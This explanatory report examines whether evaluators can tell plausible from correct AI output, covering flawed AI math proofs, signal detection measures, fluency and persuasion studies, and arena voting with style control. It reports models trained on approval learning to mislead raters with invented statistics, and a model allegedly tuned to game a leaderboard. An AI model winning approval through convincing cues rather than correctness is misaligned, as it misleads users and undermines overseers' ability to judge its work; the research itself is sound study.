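# Plausible but Wrong: Whether Evaluators Can Still Judge AI Output

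## What "plausible" and "correct" mean, and how to measure whether a judge can tell them apart

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write prose, computer code and scientific arguments that somebody then has to accept or reject. Some of this output is wrong but seems right. Researchers in AI safety, psychology and mathematics, among other fields, study how often people and automated systems catch such errors. Their findings matter to users, who act on the answers they accept, and to developers, who train models partly on records of which outputs people approved.

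One such error came to light in February 2026. Abouzaid, Blumberg, Hairer and colleagues set ten research-level mathematics problems in *First Proof* (2026) and kept their own solutions encrypted for about a week while others tried AI systems on the problems. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted its proof attempts on 14 February. It had expert feedback on some of the attempts and thought the proof for problem 2 was probably correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew that judgement because the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had persuaded it that the proof was wrong. It still gave at least five of the other nine a high chance of being correct. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* looked at the field as a whole and described most of the submissions as "very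 convincing nonsense".

Paul Nelson, who set problem 2, explained in *First Proof* how another attempt at it, by the publicly available model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, failed. The problem asks for a single mathematical object that works in every case of a certain kind. ChatGPT's proof picked a suitable object and, like Nelson's own solution, reduced the question to showing that one integral is not zero. For that step, the crux of the problem, the proof cited a "standard" existence result that never holds. An expert would have recognised the route up to that point, and mathematicians rarely stop to check facts they call "standard".

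### Plausibility, correctness and evaluators

*Plausibility* here means how likely a piece of work seems to be correct to a given evaluator, based on what that evaluator can see. *Correctness* means whether the work is right by a standard that does not depend on how it seems. An *evaluator* is any person or system that accepts, rejects, scores or ranks work, such as a paid rater, a journal referee or a piece of software. Plausibility therefore varies between evaluators, and it can change within days. OpenAI's proof for problem 2 was wrong from the start, but the company found it plausible on 14 February and no longer did on 20 February.

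Several approvals do not guarantee correctness either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript that the mathematician Q. Tang wrote with AI help. One round of review exposed a major error, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong. OSVerify, an AI checking system from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), then found another error, which invalidated the proof.

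To measure any of this, researchers need a stand-in for correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, about 34 on average. For questions about a long passage of text, they used the answer that three to five readers had chosen with no time limit. That second standard is still human judgement, though slower and pooled, as it is in most studies outside mathematics and programming. In such studies, a gap between "correct" and "accepted" is, strictly speaking, a gap between careful evaluators and hurried ones.

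An evaluator who cannot check everything infers correctness from *cues*, which are visible features such as polish, length or citations. Cues are often good evidence. Mathematicians speak of an argument's "smell", the first impression an experienced reader forms before checking individual steps. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) says that relying on smell has served the field reasonably well, because people with good intuition tend to write convincing proofs that are largely correct, while people without it tend to leave superficial faults that put a reader on guard. Cues become less reliable when a system can produce them without the correctness that used to accompany them. In one of Wen and colleagues' trials, a model argued for a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator agreed, giving the statistics as a reason.

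Several better-known terms are related to the problem here, which is whether a particular evaluator catches an error. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines a *hallucination* as an inaccurate AI output that appears plausible, whether or not an evaluator catches it. *Lying* requires an intent to deceive, but a wrong proof can convince its readers without any. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear, but a convincing error can also mislead a reader who had no preferred answer. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use *epistemia* for a condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluation. They hold that it persists even when every answer is accurate, so lower error rates would reduce the problem of accepted errors but would not cure epistemia.

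### Measuring an evaluator

Two rates describe an evaluator who can only accept or reject. The *hit rate* is the share of correct items that the evaluator accepts. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of incorrect items that the evaluator accepts; many papers call it the false positive rate or the false alarm rate. An evaluator can make either rate perfect without telling correct items from incorrect ones, since accepting everything gives a hit rate of 100% and rejecting everything gives a false acceptance rate of 0%.

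Signal detection theory, a tool from psychology, converts this pair of rates into two more useful quantities. *Discrimination* is how well the evaluator separates correct from incorrect items. *Leniency* is how readily the evaluator accepts items of any kind. The theory assumes that each item makes an impression of some strength on the evaluator, which in this setting is its plausibility. Correct items make stronger impressions on average than incorrect ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The evaluator sets a threshold and accepts whatever lands above it. Discrimination is then the distance between the centres of the two curves, and leniency depends on where the threshold sits. The formulas are:

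d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(30%) is −0.52. A d′ of zero means the evaluator accepts correct and incorrect items equally often. The value of c is negative for a lenient evaluator and positive for a strict one. The formulas assume both curves are normal and equally wide, which is only roughly true of real data.

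Three invented judges show why the quantities need separate names. The last column gives the share of accepted items that are wrong, assuming 80% of all items are correct.

| Judge | Correct items accepted | Wrong items accepted | d′ | c | Wrong share of accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 7.7% |
| More lenient | 96% | 48% | 1.80 | −0.85 | 11.1% |
| Less discerning | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 12.2% |

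The lenient judge and the less discerning judge have almost the same false acceptance rate, and at this mix of items they let through almost the same proportion of errors, but for different reasons. The lenient judge can match the baseline by raising the threshold, which a warning or a better incentive might achieve. If the less discerning judge raised the threshold enough to bring false acceptances back down to 30%, the hit rate would fall to 78%, below the baseline. That judge is less able to tell correct items from incorrect ones, and only better information, more time or more skill would fix this.

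Studies of people already distinguish sensitivity (d′) from response bias (c). In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), researchers taught analysts to recognise AI-generated pictures using 50 fake images and only 7 real ones. This imbalance might have just made the analysts more likely to call any picture fake, so the researchers calculated d′ and c separately to check whether that explained the gain in accuracy. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat human oversight of AI as a signal detection problem.

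*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied its approach to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfake videos. The AI advice was right 77% of the time. People adopted advice that contradicted their own view in 34% of cases when it was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Putting these pooled averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they were also too strict, keeping their own opinion against a more accurate adviser, which is the opposite of the excessive trust in AI that some studies report. However, much of the advice in these datasets was only a label or a probability, and people may well be less strict with a fluent argument.

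### Rarer errors that are harder to spot

How many errors get through depends on the judge's two rates and the *base rate*, the share of judged items that are correct.

If the baseline judge from the table sees 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, it accepts 720 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so 7.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the wrong answers become more convincing and the false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, the judge accepts 100 wrong answers among 820, and the wrong share rises to 12.2%. Wen and colleagues measured a similar rise in the false acceptance rate, from 29.6% to 47.9%, in a 2024 programming experiment. But if the model also improves, so that 950 of its 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts 855 correct answers and 25 of the 50 wrong ones, and the wrong share falls to 2.8%.

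Errors can become rarer and harder to spot at the same time. Someone who uses the model every day may then be right that it is getting more reliable, even as someone who tests evaluators on its wrong answers is right that the evaluators are getting worse. Even if the judge accepted all 50 wrong answers, only 5.5% of the accepted answers would be wrong, which is still better than the original 7.7%. But the judge would then be doing harm, because accepting all 1,000 answers unread would leave an error share of 5%. These percentages also count every error equally, and one wrong dosage may matter more than a hundred wrong dates.

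People also respond to the base rate. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the possibility that users will stop checking once AI is accurate often enough. Their false acceptance rate would then rise even if wrong answers were no more convincing than before. This behaviour is partly sensible, because in Berger and colleagues' model a person who is less accurate than the AI adviser does better by accepting more of its advice. We therefore need to measure d′ as well before concluding from a rising false acceptance rate that evaluators have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

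At the other end of the scale, where correct items are scarce, the same judge looks much worse. Nie and colleagues consider AI systems that churn out attempted solutions to hard research problems, most of them wrong, with human experts reading whatever a filter lets through. In the terms used here, their formula for the number of candidates that experts must read for each valid solution that the filter keeps is

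1 + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate ÷ (p × hit rate)

where p is the share of candidates that are valid. With the baseline judge as the filter and p at 80%, the result is 1.08, so experts waste almost no time. With p at 5% it is 7.3, and about 86% of what the experts read is wrong. Nie and colleagues also point out that plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, misleads badly in this setting. A filter that rejects everything is 95% accurate when 5% of candidates are valid. The baseline judge manages 71%, and is the only one of the two that ever finds anything.

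### How approval enters training

Evaluators' verdicts also shape the models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer shows people two or more outputs and records which one they choose. The developer uses these records, called *preference data*, to train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts which output an evaluator would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model until its outputs score well with the reward model. Wen and colleagues describe this as a chain of substitutes. Developers want correctness, but careful expert assessment costs too much to use at scale, so they use quick human ratings instead. Even quick ratings cost too much to collect for every training step, so developers use a reward model to approximate them. If a cue sways the raters, the reward model can learn to favor it, and the language model can then learn to produce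 it.

Developers have alternatives to human raters. An *AI judge* is a language model used to score, rank or review work, and it can do so far more cheaply than people. A *verifiable reward* is a training signal from a mechanical check, such as a test suite or a proof checker. A program that looks right but fails the tests gets no reward, although a faulty program can still get full marks if the tests are too weak to expose the fault.

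### How often leading models err in 2026

Many of the best-known experiments on evaluators used models from 2022 to 2024, which made more mistakes than current ones. Wen and colleagues' language models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes more recent results, the third batch from First Proof, which its organisers released on 14 October 2026. Five AI systems attempted ten research problems whose contributors held complete, unpublished solutions, and expert referees scored the attempts. ProofCouncil passed on nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on seven, and the other three systems on four, three and none. Eight months earlier, the organisers' own trials of Gemini 3 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on the first batch had produced correct proofs for two problems out of ten. The two results clearly point to improvement, but they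 don't give a rate because the problems differed.

We can't use three failures in ten to estimate how often systems fail on everyday questions, which are far easier. Also, not every failure is a convincing wrong answer. The third batch's scoring rules gave zero for a blank submission and could give a negative score for an incorrect one, so a system had reason to hold back a doubtful proof. Even in February, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro responded to one problem by saying that it could not solve it and offering a correct but weaker result.

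Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on eleven mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, but the main conclusions survived revision. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined the public record on ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 and found no surviving confirmed error of substance in any principal result. In one case, reviewers had faulted a correct argument because the conversion from PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, and the apparent error was resolved when somebody checked the typeset source. These findings are compatible, because a paper can contain a faulty step and still have a true theorem whose proof can be repaired. Whether the paper counts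 as "correct" depends on whether the standard applies to each step or to the conclusion, so error rates that use different standards are not comparable.

Old experiments are therefore poor evidence of how often today's models err. They are better evidence about evaluators, because a rater with three minutes in 2026 is much like one in 2024, although the errors the rater sees have changed.

### The claims at issue

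People discussing plausible errors tend to conflate four claims. The most basic is that evaluators reward plausibility over correctness. Evidence for this claim has to show that cues such as polish or length lead evaluators to favor wrong work over correct work. Showing that evaluators miss some errors is not enough, because every evaluator does.

Many writers then infer that training on evaluators' approval widens the gap between what seems right and what is right. Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, but a higher false acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether their evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more lenient. It is also unclear how much the result applies to models trained heavily with verifiable rewards.

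A more pessimistic claim is that aids cannot close the gap. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not reliably evaluate unaided, for example by having a second model point out possible flaws. The common conclusion that people cannot supervise systems more capable than themselves holds only if these methods fail, so showing that unaided people do badly is not enough to support it.

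The remaining claim is about the *knowledge commons*, the shared record of papers, encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites from which people and future models learn. The claim is that if evaluators let errors into that record, later models will learn from them and get worse. Shao describes such a loop, in which AI-generated inaccuracies pollute future training data. This can happen only if the errors survive later correction and make up enough of the training data to change what a model learns.

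## Why people take fluent text as a sign of truth

Cues such as polish or length are only as useful as their *validity*, meaning how closely they track correctness in the material a reader meets. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, give an example from a 1978 study of causes of death. Stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but homicide got far more news coverage, so the amount of coverage was a cue with poor validity for comparing the two risks.

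### Why the habit is often reasonable

*Processing fluency* is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes something in. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists sources of fluency that include the contrast between text and background, readable fonts and handwriting, clear audio and a familiar accent. Reber and Unkelbach add repetition, rhyme and coherence, and note that people seem unable to tell which of these made something feel easy. Well-organised prose is fluent in this sense even when it is wrong.

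Until recently, writing good prose took work. A writer who took the trouble to define terms and order the argument had often checked the facts too, and it is hard to write clearly about something one doesn't understand. Good prose was therefore some evidence that the content was sound, though not proof. Mathematicians rely on similar evidence when they judge whether a proof "smells" right.

Reber and Unkelbach give a more general defence of treating fluency as a sign of truth. If repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, the chance that a fluent statement is true equals the share of true statements among those a person has met. If that share is above half, someone who leans towards believing fluent statements will do better than chance. In their example, 90% of the familiar statements are true, the person believes 60% of them, and 58% of the resulting judgements are correct.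 They expect the real share to be high because people mostly say what they think is true. Also, a question such as the height of the Cheops pyramid has one true answer and countless false ones, so people should meet the true answer more often.

In that calculation, however, fluency does not help distinguish true statements from false ones. A person who believed every familiar statement would be right 90% of the time. The argument justifies only leniency, and only while the sources are mostly honest and competent.

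### Experiments on ease, delivery and belief

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people take ease of reading as a sign of truth by varying text colour, which has no bearing on whether a statement is true. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are a little harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easy ones significantly more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with roughly 0.5 for repeating a statement. The result shows that ease of reading can influence judgements of truth, but not that it outweighs other evidence.

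People can also learn to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 2007 experiment in which one group practised on easy-to-read statements that were all false and hard-to-read statements that were all true. When shown new statements, this group judged the hard-to-read ones true more often. The reversal also carried over to statements that were easy because they had been repeated. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found the reversal harder to teach when the training itself used repetition. So the link between fluency and truth seems to be learned, and new experience can seemingly change it. But the 2007 training used statements people already knew to be true or false, and readers of AI text often never find out which answers were wrong.

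In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly used a professional actor, "Dr. Fox", to test whether an impressive lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned, even if its content was "irrelevant, conflicting and meaningless", as Knight (1977) quotes their hypothesis in *The Dr. Fox Effect*. They concluded that it could. In a follow-up with 207 students, described by Discover magazine, ratings reflected how much content a lecture covered only when the delivery was dull. But students who watched lively lectures also scored higher on a 26-question test, so lively delivery was a somewhat valid sign of a useful lecture.

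Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the experiment with the original video and got the same high ratings. But when they asked students directly about learning, the students had enjoyed the lecture without believing that they had learned from it. A high rating can therefore reflect enjoyment without a false belief about having learned. The same ambiguity affects votes on chatbot answers, where raters tend to like length and citations.

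### The case for vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, argue that people are not that gullible because they have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. Without some defence, they reason, communication would often harm listeners.

Research on advice gives this view some support. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) point out in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when averaging the two would be more accurate. Berger and colleagues' participants likewise kept their own view too often when an AI system contradicted it.

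Vigilance may still work less well on chatbots. Sperber and colleagues see other people's reasons to deceive as the main danger in communication, more than their lack of competence. A chatbot that gets details of a film wrong has no obvious reason to lie, so a listener on guard against bad motives may notice nothing wrong. The listener could compare the answer with what they already know, but people often consult a chatbot because they know little about the subject.

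### Longer explanations and more facts

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well non-experts spot a model's errors. Each of 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now outdated. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

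The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. People scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Under the usual signal detection assumptions, these scores correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained usable information about their errors, most of which did not reach the reader.

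The researchers then varied the explanations, which were about 100 words long, about 30 words long, or only a statement of how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements of confidence alone.

Hedging was a more useful cue. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The vigilance view would predict this, since people responded sensibly once the text contained a valid cue. Their own answers still did not become more accurate, probably because most of them could not have found a better answer.

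Citing many facts can also make a case seem strong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

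The evidence suggests that false claims don't persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1, to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also didn't add to persuasion when the analysis controlled for the total number of claims, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found a similar pattern with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". False claims were as strongly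 associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. This is more worrying than the Dr. Fox lecture, because its later audiences did not think they had learned.

These experiments measured changes in political opinion, though, and a person can shift towards a policy without believing every claim made for it. The models' effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

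### What people do with wrong AI answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the intuitive wrong one, with a short rationale, on others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with access were also 11.7 percentage points more confident than those without.

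Participants who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the intuitive wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. This drop is smaller than the gain from correct advice, so a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still left people slightly more accurate on average than when they worked alone.

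In another of their experiments, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, though they still accepted more than half of it. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice, 92.2% against 87.6%. These averages give a signal detection d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the control group, so the participants were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just more suspicious. The experiment does not show whether the money or the feedback was responsible.

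Marcoccia and colleagues studied another defence, saying "I don't know". In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that their chatbot almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the chatbot, but only 3% when they could consult it. Across the experiments that scored accuracy, access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% when no money was at stake, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones helped, but in the last experiment it only raised accuracy with the chatbot from 7% to 14%, about half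 the accuracy of people without it.

Because the advice was nearly always wrong, these experiments provide a lot of evidence about whether people accept wrong advice, but almost none about whether they can tell it from right advice. They also don't show how often current models mislead people, since GPT-5.5 and other recent models often got all but the hardest question right.

More importantly, neither group of researchers compared well-written wrong answers with badly written ones. People may have accepted the answers because they read well, because they trusted the machine, or because agreeing was less work. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report that people evaluating chatbot answers relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But they had only three evaluators, and they changed the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds.

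### When polish stops being informative

Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, shows what happens when a cue loses its validity. The numbers here are invented. Suppose half of all papers are sound, and that 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones are polished. The chance that a polished paper is sound is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

Now suppose that AI tools help nearly everyone write well, so that 90% of sound papers and 85% of unsound ones are polished. The same calculation gives 51%, and polish has become almost worthless as evidence. Researchers have measured a loss of this kind in real scientific papers. How much it matters depends on the share of papers that are sound to begin with:

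| Share of papers that are sound | Chance that a polished paper is sound, before AI | Chance that a polished paper is sound, after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 80% | 51% |
| 95% | 99% | 95% |

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 papers, half of them sound, and accepts every polished one. Before AI, the judge accepted 500 papers, 100 of them unsound. With AI, the judge accepts 875, of which 425 are unsound, but still expects only one in five to be unsound. The judge is also too harsh on unpolished papers, whose chance of being sound has risen from 20% to 40%.

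A judge who gives up the rule avoids these mistakes but loses a quick test. Before AI, the judge could use it to set aside half the pile at a glance, though 100 of the rejected papers were sound. Now the judge could set aside only 125 papers that way, 50 of them sound, and would have to assess the remaining 875 some other way.

The last row of the table resembles asking a good current model everyday questions. The model's track record justifies believing most of its answers, but the prose barely helps the reader find the 5% that are wrong.

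## What raters' votes reward

A *preference* is a report of which output somebody likes better, for whatever reason, while a judgement of correctness is a claim about the output itself and can be mistaken. Two people can prefer different wedding toasts without either being wrong, but if they disagree about the boiling point of ethanol, at least one of them is. A vote for one answer over another can therefore be an accurate report of taste and still be poor evidence that the answer is correct.

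Most public evidence about such votes comes from *arenas*, websites where anyone can compare language models. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only afterwards learns which models wrote the answers. The site uses these votes to rank the models publicly.

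A vote for one of two answers doesn't show whether either is good. The "both are bad" button helps only partly, because people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start, so there was no sign that they had become better or worse at ranking the models.

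### Longer answers and irrelevant citations

To work out what wins votes, researchers usually start from the Bradley–Terry method, which dates from 1952 and turns wins and losses into ratings. It assigns each model a strength, and the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths. Researchers can then add a feature of the answers, such as length:

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + g × x))

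Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, x is how much longer A's answer is, and g is a coefficient that the researchers estimate from the votes. A positive g means the longer answer tends to win more often than expected from the models' strengths alone, and a g of zero means length makes no difference beyond those strengths.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models that search the web and cite what they find. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. For a sample of about 800 conversations, they had a language model split each answer into claims, compare each claim with the web page cited for it, and label the citation as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim.

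The last column of the table converts each of their coefficients into the chance that an answer with one more unit of the feature, on their normalised scale, wins an otherwise even match.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all prompts | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 53.9% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
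| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, so voters seem to have rewarded citations without checking the sources. Voters also didn't detectably penalize contradicting citations, but 800 conversations may contain too few of these to reveal a modest penalty.

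Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. Models that search more widely cite more pages and may also write better answers, so voters who preferred the better-researched answer could appear to be rewarding citations. The model sonar-pro, for example, won 63.9% of its matches when set to retrieve more web content and 57.6% at a medium setting. An "irrelevant" citation was often a loosely related page, or one from which the model had drawn an inference that went slightly beyond the text, so the claim attached to it could still be true.

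The researchers did not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Only 19.3% of the prompts were factual lookups, and most of the rest asked for recommendations, analysis, creative writing or similar work, which often has no single right answer. Three experts judged 100 of the answer pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from the experts' mistakes, since only the person who wrote a prompt knows exactly what they wanted.

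### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

Scientists' votes look different. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers with access to the cited sources judged answers to scientific questions. It measured how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature changed an answer's chance of winning.

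One of the features was the diversity of the citations, which Hou and colleagues calculated as

diversity = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a given source and the sum runs over all its sources. An answer that cites one paper ten times scores 0. An answer that divides its citations equally among four papers scores 2, whether it cites each of them once or three times.

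More diverse citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while more citations overall lowered it by 3.5. Length had no significant effect, but content that the other answer lacked raised the chance by 4.2 points, so these raters seem to have cared more about what an answer added than about its length.

Hou and colleagues also looked at a much smaller dataset, ResearchQA, with 169 usable comparisons by annotators from a pool of 31 at PhD level. Here too, raters preferred answers with fewer, more diverse citations. They also marked answers down by 10.1 points when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. But they strongly preferred longer answers.

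| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Longer answers | More citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Arena | General public | 12,652 | Won more | Won more |
| SciArena | 102 researchers | 12,249 | No significant effect | Won less |
| ResearchQA | PhD-level annotators | 169 | Won much more (+21.4 points) | Won less |

Expertise alone doesn't explain the difference between Search Arena and SciArena, because ResearchQA's raters were experts too. Access to the sources doesn't explain the results on length either, because raters had it in both scientific datasets, though they may not have opened the sources. The time raters spent may matter, but neither analysis includes it as a variable.

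The ResearchQA figure for length may be misleading, though. All 169 comparisons were between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis did not control for which model wrote each answer. If one model tended to write longer and better answers, the figure would overstate how much raters reward length.

Differences in method could account for much of the disagreement about citations. In SciArena both models wrote from the same retrieved documents, so a longer list of citations did not indicate a wider search, whereas in Search Arena each model did its own searching. Hou and colleagues also measured the number of citations separately from their diversity, so their finding that raters preferred fewer citations applies to answers with the same level of diversity. An answer that gains citations without gaining diversity mostly does so by citing the same papers again.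 Search Arena's analysis has no separate measure of diversity, so an answer that draws on more sources counts only as having more citations. Both groups of raters may have liked answers that drew on many sources, and the scientists may have disliked repetition.

Hou and colleagues did not measure how the irrelevant citations affected the human votes, so nobody has shown from these data that scientists would have noticed them. Raters did penalize mismatched reference lists, which shows that they react to some citation errors, but they could find that kind of error without leaving the page.

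### Style control and Llama 4 Maverick

A ranking built from thousands of votes can be more reliable than any single vote, but only if the voters' errors are unrelated. Suppose model A is better than model B and would win 55% of votes if their answers were equally long. A single vote is little better than a coin toss, but A would come out ahead in more than 99.9% of samples of 1,000 votes. Now suppose B's answers are one unit longer on Search Arena's scale, and that the 0.334 coefficient measures how much length itself sways voters. A's share falls to 46.7%, so B ranks first, and collecting more votes makes that wrong ranking look more certain.

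*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) introduced *style control*, Chatbot Arena's answer to this problem. The method adds four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. It then ranks the models after removing the part of the score that the formula attributes to style. With this change, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length mattered far more than the other three features.

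*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and emotional tone to the analysis. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Headings had the next largest of the formatting features, at 0.029. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped in the adjusted ranking. Surge AI, which supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, accuses Meta of tuning this version specifically to top the leaderboard. It cites the model's reply to "what time is it?", which contained bulleted options, bold text and emoji. Surge AI has a commercial interest in persuading developers that volunteers' votes are worthless, but other data support its description of the model's style. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) estimates that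 the experimental version had the longest answers and the most positive tone of nine Meta models, including the ordinary Maverick.

The drop after style control suggests that voters rewarded Maverick partly for its style. It doesn't show that Maverick's answers were wrong, or that voters preferred them to correct ones.

Style control can also overcorrect. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. If good models tend to write more thoroughly, subtracting the effect of length lowers their scores more than it should.

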